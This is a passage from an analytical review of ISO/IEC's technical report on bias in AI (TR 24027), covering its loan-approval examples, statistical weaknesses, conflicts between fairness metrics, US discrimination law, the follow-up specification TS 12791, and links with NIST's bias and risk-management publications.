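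With the same margin, the model would fail the two tests that the bank did not choose, because the false positive rates are 10 points apart. The whole gap comes from one applicant, a non-immigrant who was a bad risk but got a loan. This failure is not decisive, because the bank had given a reason for its choice of tests. But the model's pass on the chosen tests also depends on one applicant. If it had turned down one more creditworthy immigrant, the rejection gap would have been 3 points and the gap in true positive rates 2.2 points, and it would have failed both tests.

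The sample is too small. The standard error of the rejection gap is √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100), or about 4.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 ± 9 points. The results are compatible with a model that rejects immigrants twice as often as others, and also with one that favours them. Even if both rejection rates had been 11%, the bank would have needed about 1,900 applicants in each group to keep the interval within 2 points of zero. The false positive rates are based on ten people per group, so they can only change in steps of 10 points.

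The example is hypothetical, its round numbers make it easy to follow, and clause 8.4.1 says that tests should take place at "a statistically significant scale". These points are a partial defence of the example, but statistical significance is a property of a result, not of a scale, and WG 3 gives no method for working out how many people a test needs. Because engineers copy worked examples, the annex should have included a warning, and one sentence would have been enough.

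The example also goes against two of WG 3's own lessons. The bank repairs its model by removing sensitive factors, although according to clause 8.3.3.1 this often fails because other features, such as postcode or occupation, can stand in for them. The tables also count creditworthy applicants whom the model rejected, but a bank never learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid. It could test the model on past borrowers, but its loan officers chose those borrowers, so the parole problem would arise again.

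### Why the tests can conflict

In the second example, a business enters a new market with data that are of little use for judging creditworthiness. The business tests only for demographic parity, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point. The model accepts 70% of each group and passes. WG 3 rightly criticizes this model, noting that it fails every other test in clause 7, is less accurate for immigrants (80% against 90%) and could expose the business to accusations of discrimination.

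What WG 3 does not explain is that some of this failure was unavoidable. Let b be the creditworthy share of a group. The model accepts a fraction TPR of the creditworthy applicants and a fraction FPR of the rest, so:

acceptance rate = TPR·b + FPR·(1 − b)

For immigrants this is 0.813 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.70, and for the others it is 0.929 × 0.7 + 0.167 × 0.3 = 0.70. Now suppose the business also wants equalized odds, with the same TPR and the same FPR in both groups. Subtracting one group's acceptance rate from the other's gives:

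difference in acceptance = (TPR − FPR)·(b₁ − b₂)

Here b₁ − b₂ is 0.1, so the difference is zero only if TPR equals FPR. Such a model is useless because it accepts good and bad risks at the same rate. If the groups differ in creditworthiness, no model with any ability to tell good risks from bad can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Even a perfect model would accept 80% of immigrants and 70% of the others, failing demographic parity by 10 percentage points.

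A business can still combine demographic parity with equality of opportunity, but only if the false positive rates differ. If the true positive rate is 90% in both groups and the model accepts no bad risks among the immigrants, it would have to accept 30% of the bad risks among the others to reach demographic parity. The first example does not show this because each group has exactly 90 creditworthy applicants.

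WG 3 never explains that two of the four formulas can be mathematically incompatible, although the algebra would have taken only half a page. This is the most serious omission in the report, because a team that adopted all four could spend months looking for a model that cannot exist. WG 3 comes close to the point several times. Clause 5.2 mentions trade-offs between criteria, but it cites a paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on "inherent trade-offs" in risk scores only to support the remark that reducing one kind of bias can increase another. Clause 5.3 discusses trade-offs as disagreements between people, such as an admissions office that wants scholarships spread across regions and a professor who wants one for a particular student.

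### Treatments through the life cycle

Clause 8 arranges the treatments by stage of work:

| Stage | Main treatments |
|---|---|
| Inception | Identify legal duties and affected groups; consult social scientists and the groups themselves; check data sources; set acceptance criteria |
| Design and development | Check labels and the people who assign them; rebalance data; constrain the model; adjust its decisions afterwards |
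| Verification and validation | Use separate teams and independent data; compare results by group; test with users and outside data |
| Deployment | Monitor for change; retrain; publish the model's limits and its error rates by group |

Some of the report's guidance is specific enough to use. A developer can check the workers who label data by mixing in questions with known answers. After ethnicity has been removed from a model's inputs, testers can bring the ethnic data back only for the test and compare results to see whether the model still depends on ethnicity. Another technique trains a second model, the adversary, to predict a person's group from the first model's output. The developer then adjusts the first model so that it still does its task but its output reveals less about the person's group.

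Elsewhere, clause 8 mostly lists methods. It names four for finding which features most affect a model's output, but says they are "not always directly applicable" to finding bias. It seldom covers how much a treatment reduces accuracy, or which metric it worsens while improving another.

### "Positive" bias and American law

Clause 5.2 gives an example of bias with a positive effect, in which developers of a hiring system can favour one gender "in the decision phase" to make up for its past underrepresentation in a profession. Clause 8.3.3.2 lists a related technique, setting a separate decision threshold for each group.

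An American employer that followed this advice without a lawyer could break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids sex discrimination in hiring. A 1991 amendment also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of race or sex. The courts would have to decide whether a hiring model's score counts as such a test, but a separate threshold for each sex looks very much like the banned practice. An automatic bonus for every woman also goes further than the preference the Supreme Court allowed in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). In that case, the Court let a public employer count a woman's sex as one factor in a promotion, under a plan to correct a clear imbalance in jobs that women had rarely held.

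It was reasonable to expect a short warning about the example, even though it may well be lawful in other countries and an international report cannot cover every jurisdiction. The report's first editor was American, a US delegation commented on drafts, and clause 8.2.2 names two American laws. Those laws cover health insurance and consumer privacy in California, and neither deals with discrimination in hiring.

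### Generated text and editing errors

The metrics in clause 7 suit systems that sort people into classes. Clause 5.3 lists five kinds of unfair impact, including stereotyping, denigration and the erasure of groups, which are the main worries about chatbots and image generators. No formula in the report measures them. This gap was excusable in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, but it now limits the report's usefulness more than any mistake in it.

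TR 24027 also shows signs of haste. It credits Wikipedia for its central figure, a table of true and false positives and the measures derived from them. The content is standard, but buyers who pay the ISO/IEC price of 181 Swiss francs might expect a better source. Clause 8.3.1 refers readers to Annex A for software tools that are in Annex B, and Clause 8.4.1 refers them to Annex B for risk management, which is in Annex C.

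### What European assessors made of it

The most careful outside readers of SC 42's work have been European, because the AI Act relies on "harmonised standards". A system that follows one is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that nobody had previously used such standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

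Soler Garrido and colleagues thought TR 24027 could contribute. They valued its concrete methods and metrics but noted that it is not prescriptive, and they suggested combining SC 42's work with IEEE 7003. A second analysis from the Commission's research service, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements.

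The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in October 2024, was less favourable. It states that documents containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, which rules out any technical report. It adds that international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals, and that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, such as generative AI.

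The complaint about objectives is only partly fair to TR 24027. It applies to the definition of unwanted bias, which depends on the system's intended objectives. But Annex C starts from human rights and works down to the individual project, and clause 8.2.5 recommends talking directly with affected groups.

### The follow-up specification, TS 12791

SC 42 has since produced a stricter document, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791. It is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. According to the project's stated purpose, no international standard defined the steps for treating unwanted bias. An early version was "little more than an outline" when Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed it. ISO/IEC dates the start of the work to February 2022 and publication to 31 October 2024.

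The final draft, which national bodies voted on between June and September 2024, turns much of TR 24027's advice into requirements. An organisation must set its tolerances before evaluating a system, justify them and state any criteria for outputs in numbers. If accuracy differs between groups, it must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. It must test the training data, the model and the whole system, compare results for each group at risk, and document why it chose its metrics. If the training data leave out group membership but the group is identifiable, the organisation must supply that information separately so that the data can be checked.

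These are real improvements, and the bank in the first loan example would have had to explain its 2-point margin. But the draft sets no minimum sample size, and it refers readers back to clause 7 of TR 24027 for the metrics, so the conflict between those metrics remains unexplained. The draft's scope is classification and regression, but one sentence on generative AI recommends benchmarks and prompts that change only the demographic group. The draft also adds its own confusing tip that raising decision thresholds tends to give more people positive outcomes, which is true only if a high score counts against the applicant.

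Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue more broadly that bias is a highly contested concept and that TS 12791 and a European report on data quality avoid addressing the dispute directly. Their criticism is of the later specification, but it also applies to TR 24027, where WG 3 presents the metrics side by side and leaves the choice to the user. They also see a dilemma for European drafters, whose standards could end up too vague to help or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems. That dilemma is a good reason for a committee not to impose one metric on everybody, but it doesn't justify leaving out the algebra, which is the same whatever one thinks about fairness.

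In 2026, the British catalogue listed the ISO/IEC bias report as current, and ISO/IEC listed the first edition of TS 12791 as published. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC had already adopted TS 12791 as *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024).

CEN/CENELEC is also writing a standard for the AI Act, *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, which was still being drafted when Davis and Schmidt wrote in July 2025. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", in the context of the Act. This wording at least specifies who must consider the bias unwanted, but it still leaves out the people the system judges.

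## How do the reports relate to NIST's work on bias and trustworthiness?

NIST and SC 42 worked on the same subjects in the same years, and their documents resemble each other in places, but there are few documented links between them. Only one of the three reports cites NIST, and it does so once. Of the three, NIST's main AI document quotes only the ethics report, which had no American editor on record. Much of the remaining resemblance is more simply explained by both sides having read the same research papers and borrowed from the same older ISO standards.

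### What SC 42 took from NIST

The only NIST reference is in TR 24028, which cites a 2015 test of gender classification by Mei Ngan and Patrick Grother. In 2019 the same two scientists, with Kayee Hanaoka, published a much larger study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (NISTIR 8280). They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. The rate of false positives, in which the software takes two different people for the same person, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Rates were high for West African, East African and East Asian faces and low for Eastern European ones. Many algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, but the study did not examine the data and could not prove this.

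ISO/IEC published TR 24027 almost two years after NISTIR 8280, but its bibliography lists no NIST documents. The omission matters most in clause 6.3.2.1.2, which warns that a face recognition system trained on one race or gender will probably do worse on others. TR 24027 supports this warning with a workshop paper on ISO's software quality measures. NISTIR 8280 would have given readers measured error rates and an idea of how many people a serious test needs. The drafters had time to cite it, since the bibliography includes a web page accessed in July 2021.

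The bias report also draws on other American work. Annex B lists ten software tools for auditing or explaining models, including four from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle and two from Columbia University and the University of Massachusetts. The report's parole example is based on an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. This does not show that Americans helped draft the report, since anyone listing such tools in 2020 would have listed mostly American ones.

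None of the 115 entries in TR 24368's bibliography is a NIST document. The bibliography includes an article dated 13 April 2022, so the drafters were still adding sources a month after NIST released its main publication on bias. They either did not know of that publication or did not think it belonged in the bibliography.

Missing citations do not prove missing influence, because NIST could also comment through the US mirror committee.

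### What NIST took from SC 42

NIST's main publication on bias is *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Special Publication 1270 (SP 1270), by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022). Four of its six authors worked at NIST and two at BNH.AI, a law firm. None of the six is on record as an editor of the SC 42 reports.

The timing allows influence in either direction. NIST (2021) published a 30-page draft of SP 1270 in June 2021 and took comments until 10 September. TR 24027 came out in November 2021, and the final 86-page SP 1270 came out in March 2022. NIST could have used the published TR 24027 while expanding its draft, and could have seen earlier versions through the mirror committee.

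The treatment of the word "bias" in SP 1270 suggests that Schwartz and colleagues made little use of TR 24027. They give ISO's definition as "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth", from a 2006 statistical vocabulary, and reasonably object that a statistical view misses many of the risks. But four months earlier, in TR 24027, SC 42 had published a definition about how systems treat people and groups. A reader of SP 1270 could easily conclude that ISO had no better definition than the 2006 one.

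NIST kept track of SC 42's programme. A footnote in SP 1270 mentions ISO/IEC 5338, then a draft standard on the life cycle of AI systems, as another model under development. SP 1270 and TR 24027 both divide the life cycle into four very similar stages, but according to the same footnote, NIST adapted its stages from the US General Services Administration and the OECD, not from TR 24027.

Shared sources explain more of the resemblance. Both bibliographies include ProPublica's investigation, a paper by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues on human-like biases in language data, *Fairness Through Awareness* by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, and a framework by Harini Suresh and John Guttag for tracing harm through the life cycle of a model. Two groups that start from these works will produce similar lists of biases even if neither reads the other's work.

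The link is firmer in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, arranged under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its executive summary quotes TR 24368 on the meaning of "sustainability" and "professional responsibility". The framework also adapts its description of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on terminology.

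The quotations give the framework little beyond vocabulary, and the definition of sustainability originally came from an ISO guide for standards writers rather than from SC 42. They do show that NIST knew of the ethics report and considered it respectable enough to quote.

### Two ways of sorting bias

SP 1270 sorts bias into three categories: systemic, statistical and computational, and human. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the scheme came from academic work and discussions with experts. It includes many of the same biases as the three sources in TR 24027 but groups them differently.

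| Where the bias arises | TR 24027 | SP 1270 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and society | Societal bias, a heading under human cognitive bias | Systemic bias, a category of its own |
| A person's or group's judgement | Human cognitive bias | Human bias |
| Data | Data bias | Statistical and computational bias |
| Choices in building the model | Engineering decisions | Mostly statistical and computational bias |

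The important difference is in the first row. TR 24027 introduces societal bias as a cognitive bias that many individuals share. In SP 1270, systemic bias can occur without prejudice, because an institution can disadvantage a group when most people in it follow the existing rules. NIST's account is better because it covers cases such as a building without a ramp, which excludes wheelchair users whatever its architect thought of them.

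TR 24027 gives the example of a parole model trained on records of arrests and convictions. It classifies the example as societal bias in clause 6.2.8 and as a problem with labels in clause 6.3.3. Both descriptions are right, and the report allows societal bias to count as data bias too.

NIST's scheme divides the case into three problems. Police who patrol one district more heavily will make more arrests there even if every officer is fair, which is a systemic bias. Using arrests as a measure of crime is a statistical bias, which SP 1270's glossary calls measurement bias. A parole board that trusts the score too much adds human bias. The division helps because different people are responsible for each problem. A developer can look for a better label, and the board can change how it uses the score, but neither can change where the police patrol.

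TR 24027 is more useful to an engineer who already has a model and wants to know where to look for bias. NIST's SP 1270 starts earlier, with a "pre-design" stage in which the organisation asks who is making the decisions and whether the problem calls for AI. The ISO/IEC reports raise the option of not going ahead only in an annex, which lists "Terminate the project" as one of several treatments for an ethical dilemma.

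The core message of NIST's release on the final version of SP 1270 was to search more widely for the causes of bias. FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, reported that SP 1270 was the first NIST document to treat AI systems consistently as "socio-technical", meaning as products of people and institutions as well as code. SC 42 had already used the word in TR 24027, in its definition of systemic bias.

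### How large a difference is too large?

SP 1270 also helps organisations decide how big a gap between groups to tolerate, a question TR 24027 leaves open. Schwartz and colleagues added a section on American discrimination law after readers of the draft asked for one. The section distinguishes disparate treatment, in which someone is treated worse because of a protected trait such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group disproportionately.

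As a rule of thumb for disparate impact in hiring, federal agencies regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Courts have also used tests of statistical significance, but they disagree about whether a plaintiff must also show that the gap is large in practice.

The first loan example in TR 24027 shows how these tests can conflict. The bank's original model accepted 80% of immigrants and 90% of others, and the bank rejected it because the gap exceeded 2 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, so the model passes the four-fifths rule comfortably. If 100 people in each group had applied, as in the bank's retest, the usual test of significance gives:

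z = 0.10 / √(0.15 × 0.85 × 2/100) ≈ 1.98

That is just over the conventional threshold of 1.96. The same model therefore fails the bank's test, passes the agencies' rule of thumb and is borderline on significance. The four-fifths rule applies to employment, not loans, so this example is not legal analysis. It does show that a tolerance needs a reason, which TR 24027 calls for in general terms but does not demonstrate.

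NIST adds a warning about disability that applies to every metric in TR 24027. A hiring test can screen out a disabled applicant who could do the job with a reasonable adjustment, and comparing groups will not reveal this if disabled applicants as a group score as well as everyone else.

### Two lists of what makes AI trustworthy

NIST's list of characteristics of trustworthy AI changed while SC 42 was publishing. In March 2022 Schwartz and colleagues listed accuracy, explainability, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and resilience, and control of harmful bias. The 2023 framework added accountability and transparency and grouped the list into seven characteristics. The table compares these with the examples in ISO/IEC's definition of trustworthiness and the topics that TR 24028 covers elsewhere.

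| NIST framework, 2023 | Examples in TR 24028's definition | Covered elsewhere in TR 24028 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Reliability | Accuracy, robustness |
| Safe | Safety | Functional safety |
| Secure and resilient | Security, resilience, availability, integrity, authenticity | Attacks on models and data |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability, transparency | Governance |
| Explainable and interpretable | None | Explainability |
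| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | Removal of identifying details |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | None | Sources of bias, strategies for reducing it |
| No separate characteristic | Quality, usability | Controllability, predictability |

The examples in TR 24028's definition of trustworthiness could apply to ordinary software. They omit explainability and fairness, the two concerns most closely associated with AI, although the report later gives each its own clause. The report defines bias as "favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others". SC 42 replaced this with a neutral definition in TR 24027 eighteen months later.

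NIST's list also has gaps, with no heading for controllability or usability. The framework discusses human oversight, but a company that used the seven headings as its checklist could overlook the need for a way to shut the system off. Leaving out controllability is a more serious omission now than it was in 2023 because AI agents can act on their own for hours.

NIST and the ISO/IEC reports define individual terms in similar words because much of the wording has a common origin. NIST took several definitions, including those of reliability and robustness, from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness that JTC 1 published in 2022. This choice served NIST well because the vocabulary defines a robust system as one that keeps up its performance "under a variety of circumstances", which a developer can test. The definition in TR 24028 uses "under any circumstances", a standard no system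 can meet.

Like TR 24028, the framework sets no pass mark. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

### The crosswalks

NIST publishes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of its framework with parts of another document. A company that has done the work for one can use a crosswalk to see how much of the other it has covered. Matched passages deal with the same subject, but satisfying one may not satisfy the other.

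The main crosswalks to SC 42's work cover ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems. NIST released the ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk with the framework in January 2023. There appears to be no crosswalk for TR 24028, TR 24027 or TR 24368, which is understandable because crosswalks work best between two sets of actions and the reports contain no requirements.

A crosswalk to the bias report would still have been useful. Under Measure 2.11 of the framework, organisations should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but the measure does not include a formula, while Clause 7 of TR 24027 has four. An engineer carrying out Measure 2.11 would get more help from that clause than from a table of management duties, provided someone also explained that the formulas can conflict.

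### American policy from 2019 to 2024

An executive order of February 2019 required NIST to plan the government's part in AI standards. NIST published the plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, that August. Schwartz and colleagues summarise its main recommendation as "deeper, more consistent, and long-term engagement". The plan followed the American tradition in which private organisations lead on standards and federal agencies contribute expertise.

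The plan came too late to have prompted the three reports, because SC 42 had approved all three projects by April 2019. It may have encouraged federal staff to take more part in the later work on TR 24027 and TR 24368, but no public record shows that it did.

NIST's second plan, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), followed an order by President Biden and came out after all three reports. It sorted subjects by whether the science was ready for a standard, listing terminology, testing methods and risk management among the urgent ones and leaving others for later because they needed more research. This was a sensible response to the lack of measurements that ISO/IEC had admitted in TR 24028.

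### What changed in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In April he ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which weakens the practical force of SP 1270's legal section. The April order did not repeal Title VII, so private plaintiffs can still sue employers under it.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It directs NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". It also criticizes international bodies for promoting vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies for trying to shape face recognition standards. It calls for the United States to promote its own values in those bodies.

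The instruction mentions the framework but not SP 1270, NIST's main work on bias. NIST had not withdrawn SP 1270 ten months after the action plan. In captures from May 2026, its site still listed the publication, by Schwartz and colleagues, and NIST's *Identifying & Managing Harmful Bias in AI* still presented it as a first step towards methods for managing bias. The plan did not itself amend the framework, whose 2023 text relies on SP 1270 for its three categories of bias.

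There is a reasonable case for revision. The framework's Govern 3 item asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion in managing AI risk. This is a staffing policy, not a property of an AI system, and a measurement agency has no special authority on it. Officials who advise companies on misinformation can also seem to be telling them which opinions to suppress. In NIST's own report, Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that socio-technical approaches are an emerging area that still needs measurement techniques. A shorter framework, limited to what people can test, might keep the trust of both political parties.

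The case against the revision is stronger where it changes how the framework treats bias itself. The error rates in NISTIR 8280 are measurements, and a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person whatever the government's view of diversity programmes. In the parole case, a team that is not allowed to consider how institutions behave will find nothing wrong with the arrest records, because the records accurately list arrests. Companies and foreign governments have also matched their own documents to the 2023 text, and they will be slower to do so again if each new administration edits it. NIST could drop the staffing item with little loss, but removing the analysis of systemic bias would make the framework less effective.

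A revision might also remove the clearest link to SC 42. One of the two passages that quote TR 24368 is about sustainability, and an editor told to remove references to climate change could well cut that passage too.

In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot of a more direct way to influence international standards, called "zero drafts". NIST staff collect suggestions from anyone interested, publish an outline, write a preliminary text and offer it to a standards body, whose members can change or reject it. The first topics included documentation of models and datasets, and methods of testing and evaluation.

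NIST's zero drafts could speed up committee work, which took more than three years for each of the reports on bias and ethics. Other countries may not welcome a first text from the US government, but a public first draft would let outsiders compare what NIST proposed with what the committee published.
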